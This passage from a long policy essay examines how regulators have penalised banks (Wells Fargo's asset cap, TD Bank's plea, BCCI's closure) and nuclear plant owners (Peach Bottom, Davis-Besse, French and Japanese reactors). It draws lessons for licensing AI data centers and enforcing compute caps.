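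Andersen was an unusual company, though. Its business depended on its reputation for honesty, and several large clients, including Merck and Delta Air Lines, had left before the indictment became public. It also faced enormous lawsuits over Enron, and regulators had already punished it over its audit of Waste Management, a garbage company. It might well have failed without an indictment. In *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013), Gabriel Markoff tested the wider fear that convictions destroy companies. He looked at the publicly traded companies that federal courts convicted from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had gone out of business because of the conviction.

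His result can't settle the question for banks, because prosecutors probably avoided charging the companies they thought most likely to collapse. Better evidence came soon afterwards, when several banks pleaded guilty and no panic followed. Credit Suisse pleaded guilty in May 2014 to helping Americans evade taxes, and BNP Paribas the next month to violating sanctions. In May 2015 JPMorgan Chase, Barclays, the Royal Bank of Scotland, UBS and a subsidiary of Citigroup agreed to plead guilty over the rigging of currency or interest rates.

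HSBC could therefore probably have survived a guilty plea. But in the later cases prosecutors had talked to the regulators first, and the banks had good reason to expect to keep their licenses. The pleas show that a large bank can survive a conviction when regulators are willing to protect it from the consequences. We can learn very little from them about what would happen if a regulator revoked a convicted bank's license. New York came closest to doing so with BNP Paribas, when it barred parts of the bank from directly clearing certain dollar payments for a year but did not restrict the rest of the business.

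### Wells Fargo's seven years under a cap

Wells Fargo employees, under heavy pressure to meet sales targets, had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, which became a national scandal in 2016. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve let the bank keep operating but capped its total assets at their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The order also required better governance, and the Fed said the bank would replace three directors, according to *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) from ICBA, a trade group for small banks.

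Total assets are everything a bank owns, including the loans it has made, its securities and its cash. A cap on them also limits deposits, because a $1 million deposit adds $1 million to the bank's cash. The Fed measured Wells Fargo's assets as a daily average over two quarters, so an unusually busy week would not put the bank in violation. The bank was free to change its mix of business within the limit, for example by selling securities to make room for loans or by expanding businesses that earn fees without needing many assets, such as advising on mergers.

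The cap constrained Wells Fargo more as time passed. Deposits poured into American banks in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Wells Fargo had to turn away money from some corporate customers. In April 2020 the Fed exempted emergency loans to small businesses under government programs from the cap, but required the bank to give up what it earned on them. The exemption protected the public from a side effect of the cap without letting the bank profit.

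The bank's lost profit depends on how fast it would otherwise have grown. Bloomberg estimated in August 2020 that the cap had cost it about $4 billion by then. Bank of America's growth allows a rough estimate for the whole period. Its assets rose by about 43% from the end of 2017 to the end of 2024. At the same rate, Wells Fargo would have reached $2.79 trillion in assets, or $840 billion above its cap. If the gap had opened steadily, it would have averaged $420 billion over the seven years. Large banks earn around 1% a year on their assets, so the lost profit comes to about $4.2 billion a year, or $29 billion in all.

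That estimate is probably high. Wells Fargo's reputation had suffered, so it might have grown more slowly than Bank of America even without the cap. Growth would also have required more capital from its shareholders. Even at half the estimate, the cap would have cost far more than HSBC's $1.92 billion settlement. Wells Fargo could still bear the cost, since it earned about $120 billion over the same seven years.

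The Fed set conditions for lifting the cap that the bank could not meet by paying. According to Wells Fargo (2025), it had to make its board more effective, improve its programs for managing compliance and operational risk across the firm, and then undergo an independent review. Its managers at first expected to finish by 2019. In 2018, after pressure from Senator Elizabeth Warren, Fed chairman Jerome Powell agreed that the Fed's full board would vote before lifting the cap, so no official could lift it quietly.

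On June 3, 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that Wells Fargo had met all the conditions for lifting the cap. The Fed had checked the outside reviews and done its own, and it left the rest of the 2018 order in force. regreport.info's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) quotes a statement by Michael Barr, the Fed's head of bank supervision until that February, crediting focused management, a strong board and strict supervision. The bank's shares jumped, which suggests that investors thought the limit still mattered. The cap eventually got Wells Fargo to repair its controls, but it worked slowly. Other regulators kept finding serious violations in the meantime, and in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered the bank to pay $3.7 billion over mishandled loans and accounts, though some of that conduct predated the cap.

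### TD Bank pleads guilty and keeps its charter

The violations at TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, began in January 2014, about a year after HSBC's settlement, and lasted until October 2023. From 2018 to early 2024, the bank did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through it. Employees joked that its slogan, "America's Most Convenient Bank," was true for criminals. In October 2024 the bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a combined $3.09 billion or so.

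This time prosecutors insisted on guilty pleas, but they chose charges that did not trigger the mandatory charter hearing. The bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, but under the general conspiracy statute, not the money-laundering statute named in the banking law. Its parent company, which had no bank charter to lose, pleaded guilty to the underlying Bank Secrecy Act violations. In a letter to the Justice Department, Warren (2024) called this "absurd legal gymnastics" and said the settlement appeared to have been crafted to avoid the hearing.

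The U.S. Department of Justice replied in December 2024 that it had consulted the OCC, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators before charging the bank. It listed eleven factors that prosecutors must weigh, including harm to employees, shareholders and the public, but did not explain why it had used the general conspiracy statute. Prosecutors can choose a charge for ordinary reasons, such as what they can prove and what the defendant will sign, so Warren's case isn't proved. However, the money-laundering statute has its own conspiracy offense, and charging the bank with it would have obliged the Comptroller to start proceedings against the charter.

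Congress had tried to limit the Comptroller's discretion with a strict rule, as Kydland and Prescott recommended. But prosecutors choose the charges, which can determine whether the rule applies. A law requiring revocation after a third violation of a compute cap would have the same weakness if an official could record the third violation as an unregistered training run instead.

Regulators turned to a growth cap for TD as well. Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, had said in January 2023 that his agency would consider growth restrictions for banks that failed to fix known problems on time, according to American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay*. The OCC capped the combined assets of TD's two American banks at US$434 billion, their level on September 30, 2024. The cap does not cover TD's securities business or anything in Canada, according to TD Bank Group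 (2024). TD also planned to rearrange its American balance sheet to leave room for customers' needs, so the cap was less tight than it sounds.

Unlike Wells Fargo's cap, this one provides for further cuts. According to an OCC fact sheet (2024), if TD misses the deadlines for its repairs, the agency may order it to shrink by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year of noncompliance. The first cut could be about $30 billion. Five full cuts in a row would leave the two banks about 30% smaller, at $302 billion. This divides a large threat into small ones, as Schelling advised. TD also needs the agency's consent to open branches or enter new markets, and its directors must justify their spending on repairs before they pay any dividend.

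TD agreed to all this in a consent order (OCC, 2024), in which it also waived its rights to a hearing and to any court review. The order lasts until the OCC ends it, and the OCC's decision on a request for release is final. TD does not count as compliant until the OCC has verified that its repairs work and have kept working for some time. The banks accepted growth caps because they considered the alternatives worse. An operator fighting the revocation of a data center license would not give up its rights to a hearing and court review.

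TD is still working on the repairs, so under the order's terms the cap on the size of its American banks should still apply. Its chief executive said in December 2026 that he expected management to finish its part during 2027, after which the work must still pass validation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports* (2026). The bank spent US$561 million on the effort in 2026. Despite the cap, it has announced plans for 100 new American branches by the end of 2028, subject to regulators' approval, and the whole group's quarterly profit rose to C$4.20 billion from C$3.28 billion a year earlier, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD raises dividend, reports $4.20B Q4 profit, up from $3.28B a year* (2026).

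Ni (2026), in *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*, reports that two former mid-level TD employees were sentenced to prison in July 2026 for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars through the bank's accounts. Part of the "too big to jail" complaint was always about executives rather than banks, and imprisoning mid-level staff doesn't address that part.

### Plans for closing a bank safely

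After the 2008 financial crisis, governments tried to lower D by making it less damaging to close a large bank. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest American banking groups to write wind-down plans, often called living wills, for going through bankruptcy without wrecking the financial system. A plan identifies the services that must continue, the subsidiaries that provide them, the money and staff each one would need, and the parts that could be sold.

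The Fed and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, review the plans. If both find a plan inadequate and the bank doesn't fix it, they can restrict its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In December 2016, before the Fed capped Wells Fargo's growth, the two agencies found that the bank had not corrected its plan. They barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying nonbank companies, and threatened to cap the assets of its nonbank businesses. Wells Fargo submitted an acceptable plan within months.

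The FDIC has a quicker procedure for the bank itself, called receivership. The authority that granted the charter closes the bank, usually on a Friday, and appoints the FDIC to take control. The FDIC looks for a healthy bank to take over the accounts and branches. If it can't find one in time, it sets up a temporary "bridge bank" and keeps looking. Shareholders usually lose everything and managers lose their jobs, but on Monday customers can use their cards as before. The old bank's license is gone, but a new operator continues the service. Governments have also replaced the operators of a casino and an electric utility, using looser versions of this approach.

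Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. Some of its assets were bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were far above the $250,000 insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and had asked for another $100 billion by the next morning, when California's regulator closed the bank. Over the weekend New York closed Signature Bank too, and federal officials used an emergency exception to protect every depositor at both banks. In May regulators closed First Republic, with about $229 billion in assets, and sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase the same morning.

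Regulators can end the charter of a $200 billion bank in a day, but they have done so in response to insolvency or a run, when waiting would have made things worse. Closing a profitable bank as a punishment would cause damage that could otherwise be avoided. An AI data center is more likely to be in the profitable bank's position, with paying tenants and a violation on its record.

The plans helped less than hoped. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan with the FDIC only three months before it failed, and the FDIC did not find a buyer until late March. In the same month Credit Suisse, which had one of the most elaborate plans in the world, came close to failing. The Swiss government judged that carrying out the plan would be too dangerous and instead arranged a sale to the bank's main rival, UBS, with public guarantees. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of regulators,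 later concluded that the plan could have worked. Owners of other large banks may well expect the authorities not to use the plans in the next crisis either.

A licensing agency could copy two parts of bank receivership that worked: the FDIC had the legal authority to take control of a bank within hours, and the bank kept serving customers while the FDIC looked for a buyer. A data center would be simpler than a bank to run until it was sold, because customers can't remove its chips the way depositors withdraw money. But an FDIC for data centers would need engineers, a source of money for electricity bills, and a buyer other than the handful of companies that already dominate the industry. Selling to one of those companies would make it even larger, as happened when the largest American bank bought First Republic.

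### BCCI, a large bank that regulators did close

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) reported about $20 billion in assets and had offices in around 70 countries. Its founder had registered it in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands and ran it mainly from London, so no single regulator supervised all of it. In 1988 American prosecutors charged it with laundering drug money. It pleaded guilty in 1990 but kept operating. In June 1991 its auditors, Price Waterhouse, reported to the Bank of England that BCCI had committed fraud on a vast scale for years, using false accounts to hide enormous losses. On July 5 regulators in several countries seized its offices at the same time.

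The closure hurt many innocent people. Small businesses in Britain's Asian communities lost access to their money, as did the Western Isles council in Scotland, which had about £23 million on deposit. Liquidators took two decades to recover most of what creditors were owed. There was no general panic, because other large banks had little money at stake in BCCI.

BCCI's license was easier to revoke than HSBC's would have been, because the bank was insolvent, its leaders had organized the fraud themselves, and no powerful government treated its survival as a national interest. Its main owners, in Abu Dhabi, had been preparing a rescue and protested the closure, but they could not stop the Bank of England. A government inquiry led by the judge Thomas Bingham found in 1992 that the Bank of England should have acted sooner. It had received warnings for years and had supported the plan to reorganize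 BCCI as late as 1991. Its governor, Robin Leigh-Pemberton, told members of Parliament that Britain would have fewer banks if it closed one for every fraud.

BCCI is only a partly encouraging counterexample. Regulators closed a bank that operated in dozens of countries, and the financial system coped. But the threat of closure evidently deterred nobody at the bank, and regulators did not close it because of its money-laundering conviction alone, but when they had proof that there was no sound business left to save.

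### Why a growth cap could last

A cap does little immediate damage, so a regulator can easily justify it. Wells Fargo's customers kept their accounts, and borrowers it had no room for could usually go to another bank. With D close to zero, even a modest gain in compliance or reputation is worth having. But the cost to the bank grew for as long as it failed to comply. By the rough estimate above, each year under the cap cost Wells Fargo more than twice HSBC's entire settlement.

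A cap also stays in place without any further decision, whereas revoking a charter takes several decisions, and lobbyists can prevent it by stopping any one of them. Once the Fed had signed its 2018 order, delay worked against Wells Fargo, because the bank had to persuade the Fed to act. The Fed would have drawn public criticism for lifting the cap early but drew hardly any for leaving it in place another year.

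A mistaken growth cap also does less damage than a mistaken revocation. If the Fed had misjudged Wells Fargo, it could have removed the cap and let the bank grow again, with some profit lost but its customers and staff still in place. When the pandemic made a change useful, the Fed adjusted the cap within weeks. Examiners could also check compliance from balance sheets that the bank already had to file. A growth cap on chips would need a similarly routine and reliable count.

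It's hard to know how much the threat of losing their charters led banks to accept growth caps. Ayres and Braithwaite would say that banks accept caps because regulators can impose something worse, and TD's willingness to sign away its right to a hearing fits that. But HSBC's case suggests that large banks had good reason to doubt that anyone would revoke their charters. Banks also constantly need regulators' approval for mergers, branches and new products, and the risk of refusal may have mattered more.

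The cap has limits as a deterrent. A company that doesn't want to grow loses nothing, and a cap doesn't stop a harmful activity that the company can continue at its present size. Wells Fargo's punishment also did little to deter TD, which kept running the monitoring system that led to its own cap for more than five years while the Fed held Wells Fargo to its 2017 size.

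## Nuclear plants: reactors ordered shut and one allowed to run

Nuclear regulators have gone further than bank regulators by ordering working reactors to stop. The American regulator kept one plant closed for two years because its operators slept on the job. But regulators have nearly always suspended operations and let the reactor restart once the owner met their conditions.

### What the NRC can do to a reactor

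The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its staff grade most violations from severity level IV, the mildest, to level I. The mildest formal penalty is a notice of violation, which tells the owner what rule it broke. Harsher penalties are fines and then orders to modify, suspend or revoke the license, according to the NRC's enforcement policy. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called this range of penalties "graduated sanctions," and it resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

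The fines are small for businesses of this size. According to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the NRC could then charge up to $120,000 per violation per day. An 882-megawatt reactor, the size of Davis-Besse in Ohio, earns about $635,000 a day if electricity sells for $30 per megawatt-hour, so the maximum daily fine for one violation was less than a fifth of its daily revenue. In all of fiscal year 2003, the NRC proposed $120,000 in fines against power plants, split between two owners. It now responds to most problems with extra inspections and reserves fines mainly for willful violations, conduct that obstructs its work, and violations that caused actual harm.

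GAO counted only one enforcement order to shut down an operating power plant in the NRC's first 28 years, against Peach Bottom in 1987. That count evidently omits March 1979, when the NRC made five eastern reactors shut down because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The NRC appears never to have revoked a commercial power reactor's operating license as a punishment.

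The NRC rarely orders a reactor to shut down, which makes the agency look weaker than it is. An owner in serious trouble usually shuts its reactor down itself and then agrees in writing not to restart without the NRC's approval. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, stopped all five of its operating reactors this way in 1985 over management and safety problems, and one of them did not run again until 2007. Owners might cooperate less if the NRC could not order reactors to shut down and stay shut.

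### Peach Bottom, closed for two years

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that control room operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. A week later the agency ordered Unit 3 to shut down within 36 hours, according to an NRC notice to other plants. Unit 2 was already off for refueling and had to stay off.

Milder penalties had not worked. According to GAO's 1989 report *Nuclear Regulation*, Peach Bottom had received eight notices of violation since 1970 and paid $485,000 in fines, an average of less than $29,000 a year for one of the largest plants in the region.

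The NRC eventually found that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties. At least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once, and on another occasion several were playing video games, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. Managers had either failed to notice or put up with it. The NRC issued the order because it had lost "reasonable assurance" that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, would run the plant safely. It didn't have to show that an accident was close or that any equipment was broken.

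To restart, the company had to find the problem's root causes, propose remedies and get the NRC to accept them. The company was still revising its plan in April 1988. Members of Congress asked that spring what would be enough, and the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, answered that the agency decides on specific corrections for each plant it closes for safety reasons, and that Peach Bottom needed substantial changes. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged the NRC's handling of the restart reasonable but recommended that the agency write general criteria. Without them, an owner can't tell how long a suspension will last, and a regulator can't easily show that it treats owners alike.

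The commissioners voted 3 to 0 in April 1989 to let the plant restart. By then the company had retrained its operators, 24 of whom had worked there before the shutdown, and replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones. The company's chairman and president had both left. The plant still needed several months of checks, with NRC inspectors watching, before it could reach full power.

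The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million for changes to the plant, electricity from other suppliers and its share of a fine. The NRC's staff recommended penalties for both the company and individual operators in Stello (1988), *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. The fine for the plant was $1.25 million, the largest in the agency's history at the time, and the shutdown cost about 200 times as much. Like Wells Fargo under its growth cap, the company lost money every month until it satisfied the regulator, but Peach Bottom earned nothing during its shutdown, whereas the cap only slowed Wells Fargo down.

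The NRC does not always close a plant when staff sleep on duty. After guards at Peach Bottom also fell asleep at work, it responded in February 2008 with a "White" finding, the second mildest of four grades, and let both reactors run. The 1987 offenders were the operators controlling the reactor. *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the NRC, points out that those operators had slept deliberately and their managers had tolerated it.

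### Davis-Besse and the order that nobody issued

The reactor at Davis-Besse, on Lake Erie near Toledo, sits in a steel vessel with a lid about six inches thick. Sixty-nine metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid and guide the control rods. In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some of the nozzles there. If such a crack goes all the way around, the pressure inside the vessel can shoot the nozzle out and let the cooling water escape. The fuel could then melt if the backup systems failed.

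In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of all 69 reactors of this general type what they planned to do. It suggested that the owners of the 12 most at risk inspect the nozzles by December 31, which they could do only with the reactor off, or explain why it was safe to wait. By mid-November the owners of ten had inspected or agreed to, and the owner of one in Michigan had obtained 19 extra days. The twelfth was Davis-Besse, whose owner, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it refueled the reactor at the end of March. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had turned out to have cracks.

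The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from inside, later reconstructed what happened next. Arora (2013), an engineer who wanted the agency to learn from the episode, passed on the full report in *Davis-Besse*. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant by December 31. Lawyers and senior managers agreed to it, and the director of reactor regulation wrote that running the plant past that date without an inspection was unacceptable. On November 21 the draft went to the commissioners with a note that staff would wait at least five working days before issuing it.

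On November 27 a senior NRC manager telephoned the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, told him about the order and asked what the company could do to avoid it. By that afternoon FirstEnergy had offered to shut down on February 16, six weeks earlier than it had planned. Until then it would run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler, do less maintenance on backup systems while the reactor was running, and have a control room operator ready to start the emergency cooling.

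Between 12 and 16 NRC staff members met the next day and voted twice. In the first vote, three people chose to go ahead with the order rather than accept the offer. For the second, the manager running the meeting asked only whether anyone expected a nozzle to blow out, or some other serious event, before February 16, and nobody did. This test was much easier for the company than the one in the draft order, which had required FirstEnergy to show that its nozzles were sound. Now any doubters had to predict an accident within 11 weeks. The NRC dropped the order.

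GAO examined the risk estimate behind this decision. The NRC put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a leak at about one in 50 per year, and the chance that such a leak would damage the reactor's core at about one in 370. Together, these give a one in 18,500 chance of core damage per year. For the seven weeks after December 31, the agency put the chance at about one in 200,000. Its guidance on license changes normally ruled out any increase above one in 100,000 per year, so the yearly estimate was more than five times the limit. NRC officials answered that the risk was temporary and that they had accepted higher ones at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it left out corrosion.

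Corrosion turned out to be the main danger. The cooling water contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. After the February shutdown, workers found a few cracked nozzles, about as many as the NRC had predicted. In March they also found a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid. Acid had leaked through a crack, probably for at least four years, and dissolved the steel down to a stainless lining. The lining was less than a third of an inch thick and had started to bulge. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months. By that estimate, it would have held until the end of March, but in the worst case it would have failed a few weeks later.

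### The owner's money

The inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the extension was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the owner. FirstEnergy had told NRC officials that an extra outage so soon before the planned one would be expensive, that replacement fuel would not arrive until February, and that northwestern Ohio might run short of electricity in winter. The NRC also had a formal goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on its licensees, and the director of reactor regulation said it was appropriate to consider their costs as long as safety came first. The inspector general added that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

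FirstEnergy didn't dispute that money had influenced its own managers. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, company spokesman Todd Schneider said FirstEnergy's investigation had found too much emphasis on production and too little on safety, and that ten managers and executives had left as a result. He also said the company had not known before the shutdown that acid could damage the lid.

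The commissioners unanimously rejected most of the criticism. Their chairman wrote in Meserve (2003), *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, that staff had let the plant run only after agreeing that the cracks posed no significant safety concern for those weeks. He argued that the NRC had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and that the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about cracks. He thought it unfair to judge the staff by corrosion nobody had known about. He conceded that they should have recorded their reasons, which they didn't write up for FirstEnergy until a year later.

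Meserve was right that staff could not have weighed the corrosion in November, because they did not know about it. He was less convincing about the order. The director of reactor regulation had told the inspector general that he never intended to issue it, because he thought he lacked a legal basis. Meserve replied that no senior colleague remembered the director raising this doubt, and that the agency would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. If the director was telling the truth, the NRC was bluffing, but the threat still got the reactor shut six weeks early. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the claim about money.

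The estimates were also distorted because FirstEnergy had misled the NRC. In January 2006 the company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant running. A regulator follows through on a threat when H + R > D. FirstEnergy had made H look smaller by overstating its past inspections, and it was also the main source of information on the size of D.

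The NRC proposed a $5.45 million fine in April 2005 (NRC, *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations*, 2005). It was the largest the agency had ever proposed. The nuclear subsidiary FENOC accepted responsibility and paid, but declined to address the allegation that it had acted willfully. The NRC also issued orders barring three former employees from nuclear work for five years and a fourth for one year.

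The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution, as HSBC's did. FirstEnergy's subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, according to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006). Prosecutors indicted two former employees and a contractor, and juries later convicted the employees and acquitted the contractor. The Vindicator's *Nuke plant owners agree to $28M fine* compared the sum with the parent company's annual income of $878 million. The payment equaled about 12 days of that income.

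The Justice Department said the $28 million penalty reflected the revenue the company gained from the delay. The reactor could have produced about 995,000 megawatt-hours between December 31 and February 16, so the penalty was about $28 per megawatt-hour, roughly the price of electricity at the time. A penalty roughly equal to the revenue gained is too small to deter a company that has any chance of escaping detection.

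The shutdown cost about $640 million, according to GAO, or 19 times the two penalties together. Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004 while FirstEnergy installed another lid, replaced the plant's management and worked through a list of repairs that the NRC had to approve. Even then, the NRC did not need to order a shutdown, because the plant was already off when workers found the hole. The plant kept its license, which the NRC has since extended to 2037.

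### France tests its steel as winter approaches

In October 2016 France's nuclear safety authority, ASN, had reason to suspect the steel in the steam generators of 18 of the country's 58 reactors. These generators use heat from the reactor to boil water for the turbines. The bowl-shaped base of each generator holds hot, pressurized water from the reactor, and some of these bases contained too much carbon, which can make steel brittle. Twelve reactors had bases made by a Japanese foundry, and the carbon levels in those were especially high.

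Seven of the 12 were already off for planned work or had finished it. ASN announced in *Additional inspections required on steam generators of five EDF reactors* that the other five had to stop for tests within three months instead of waiting until they next refueled. The five were Civaux 1, Fessenheim 1, Gravelines 4 and Tricastin 2 and 4. Their owner, EDF, which runs all French power reactors and was mostly state-owned, had sent data meant to show that they were safe. According to World Nuclear News' *Five French units to undergo steam generator checks*, ASN wanted the actual parts checked against those data, and EDF could do this only with the reactors off.

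Together the five reactors could produce about 5,100 megawatts, or 8% of French nuclear capacity. Many French homes have electric heating, and each drop of one degree Celsius adds about 2,400 megawatts to peak demand, so losing all five at once would have strained the grid about as much as a two-degree drop. With other reactors also off, the grid operator expected to have about 10,000 megawatts less nuclear power than in the previous winter. It announced that in a severe cold spell it might have to cut off some factories, lower the voltage or, as a last resort, black out districts in turn.

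POWER Magazine counted 20 reactors offline in late October and described the strain on supply across Europe. On the evening of November 7, the French wholesale electricity price rose to about €874 per megawatt-hour for one hour, compared with an average of about €37 for the year. ASN's order was only partly responsible, because some of the 20 reactors were off for ordinary maintenance and EDF spread out the early shutdowns. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Tricastin 4 would stop on October 22 and Fessenheim 1 on December 10.

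By mid-January ASN had approved nine of the 12 reactors for restart. A cold spell was coming, and EDF asked for two more weeks before it had to begin testing Tricastin 2, because of the risk to the grid. ASN agreed that this was safe and set a deadline of February 3, according to its *Carbon concentration anomaly in the steel*. EDF also wanted to keep Civaux 1 running until the end of March, and ASN was still studying that request.

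Like the NRC, the French regulator gave an owner extra time partly because people needed the electricity. But it did so for one reactor, after most of the others had passed their tests, and it published its reason within days. The NRC gave Davis-Besse seven weeks past the deadline when all the similar reactors had failed their tests, and took a year to explain why.

ASN was stricter when it had evidence of a specific defect. In July 2016 it suspended the certificate for a steam generator at Fessenheim 2 because the foundry had not made a part to the approved design and had hidden this. The reactor stayed off until 2018. ASN (2017) noted that France had seen faults common to many reactors before. ASN had argued for years that the country needed enough spare generating capacity to shut several reactors at once.

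### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and a regulator that waited

The Japanese plant at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world. Its owner, TEPCO, also owned the Fukushima plant where three reactors melted down in 2011. All seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had been off since soon after that disaster, and TEPCO was preparing to restart Unit 7 when serious security failures came to light. An employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card. In January 2021 TEPCO reported that a contractor had damaged intruder-detection equipment, and it then found more faults, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*.

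In April 2021 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the site or load it into a reactor. TEPCO kept its license and could still maintain the plant, but could not restart it without loading fuel. The ban was the first of its kind, according to The Independent's *TEPCO's operational ban is lifted*. It covered the only nuclear plant TEPCO could still hope to use, while the company was paying to clean up Fukushima and compensate the people it had displaced.

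The government wanted the plant running again. It had controlled TEPCO since a rescue in 2012, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas far more expensive. That March, officials issued their first warning of a power shortage in the Tokyo region. In August the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, named two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa among those he hoped to restart from the summer of 2023. But in May 2023 the regulator decided that TEPCO still fell short on four of 27 points and kept the ban in place.

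Japan's nuclear regulator, the NRA, lifted its ban on fuel activities at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on December 27, 2023, after about two years and eight months, according to World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, the regulator also reconsidered whether TEPCO was fit to run a nuclear plant at all and concluded that it was "eligible", confirming a judgment from 2017.

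TEPCO has estimated that one working reactor would add about 100 billion yen to its annual profit. At that rate, the ban might have cost TEPCO as much as 270 billion yen for Unit 7 alone. The true cost was probably much lower, because TEPCO also needed consent from the local prefecture, Niigata, which it did not get until late 2025. Unit 6 restarted in January 2026, as PINA's *Japan restarts nuclear power plant almost 15 years since Fukushima disaster* (2026) reported. By June it was helping to meet demand in a global oil crisis, and the government was pushing for more restarts, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (2026).

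Unit 7 is still off. It will start more than a year behind schedule because TEPCO is late in building a backup control facility that Japan requires in case of a terrorist attack, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). The regulator applies a simple, fixed rule of the kind Kydland and Prescott favored. Each plant has five years to finish the facility after approval of its detailed construction plans, and a reactor without one can't run after that. Utilities asked for more time in 2019, and the regulator refused. In March 2020, a working reactor at Sendai, in southern Japan, had to stop for about eight months.

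### What let regulators stop a reactor

Any large power plant can fail without warning, so grid operators keep other plants in reserve. Reactors also have to stop every year or two to refuel. At Davis-Besse and in France, owners and regulators were mostly arguing about the date of a shutdown that was coming anyway. Philadelphia Electric bought power elsewhere for two years. Japan had gone without Kashiwazaki-Kariwa for nine years when the regulator banned it from loading fuel, so the ban interrupted nobody's supply. A large AI data center has no annual shutdown for its customers to prepare for, and it's much less clear who could replace its computing.

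A mistaken shutdown would also have done limited damage, because an owner that met the regulators' conditions could restart its reactor. An unnecessary shutdown would have cost Davis-Besse a few weeks of revenue. But a suspension that is tolerable for a reactor could ruin a data center. Two years is 5% of the 40 years for which the NRC first licensed reactors, but 40% of the life of a data center that its owner writes off over five years. A two-year suspension would therefore cost the $30 billion site in the earlier example about $12 billion, even if the regulator then let it restart.

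A long wait for approval may lead an owner to close a reactor even if no regulator revokes its license. In January 2012 a steam generator at San Onofre in California leaked, and the owner needed the NRC's approval to restart. It proposed running one reactor at 70% power for five months. In June 2013, while the NRC was still studying the plan, the owner closed the plant for good because it could no longer tell when, or whether, the plant would be allowed to run.

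Governments have found it easier to give up a very expensive reactor if nobody depended on it yet. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost $5.5 billion and was ready for a full-power license in April 1989. But local officials had refused to take part in evacuation plans, and its owner was about to sell it to New York State for $1 so that the state could dismantle it. The investors agreed to lose the plant largely because customers would pay for it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the company would get ten annual rate increases of up to 5% each in return. Together, these could raise customers' bills by as much as 63%.

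All these regulators had some protection from politicians. French law gave ASN's commissioners six-year terms that the government could not cut short. Japan created its regulator in 2012 to replace an agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the new regulator kept TEPCO waiting even as the prime minister asked for restarts. The NRC was also legally independent, but it backed down at Davis-Besse without any politician intervening. Regulators can also lose their independence, as the NRC's case shows. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of its five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without accusing him of misconduct.

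Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse differed most in what the NRC thought it had to prove. Witnesses had seen Peach Bottom's operators asleep, but nobody could see a crack at Davis-Besse without shutting the reactor down, and staff believed they could not order a shutdown for a leak unless they knew there was one. GAO called this a Catch-22 and recommended written guidance on when to close a plant, but the NRC replied that its existing guidance was enough. The December 31 deadline made things worse because staff had picked it for convenience and could not explain to the commissioners' advisers why January 5 would be more dangerous. ASN avoided having to prove a defect by making EDF prove that its steel was sound.

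A data center regulator would often be in the NRC's position. It might suspect that a training run had exceeded the compute cap but be unable to prove it without the operator's records. A licensing law could let the agency suspend large training runs whenever an operator fails to produce those records, until it does. The agency would then have to show only that the records were missing, not that the run had exceeded the cap.

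## Crown Melbourne and Pacific Gas and Electric: keeping the service while disciplining the operator

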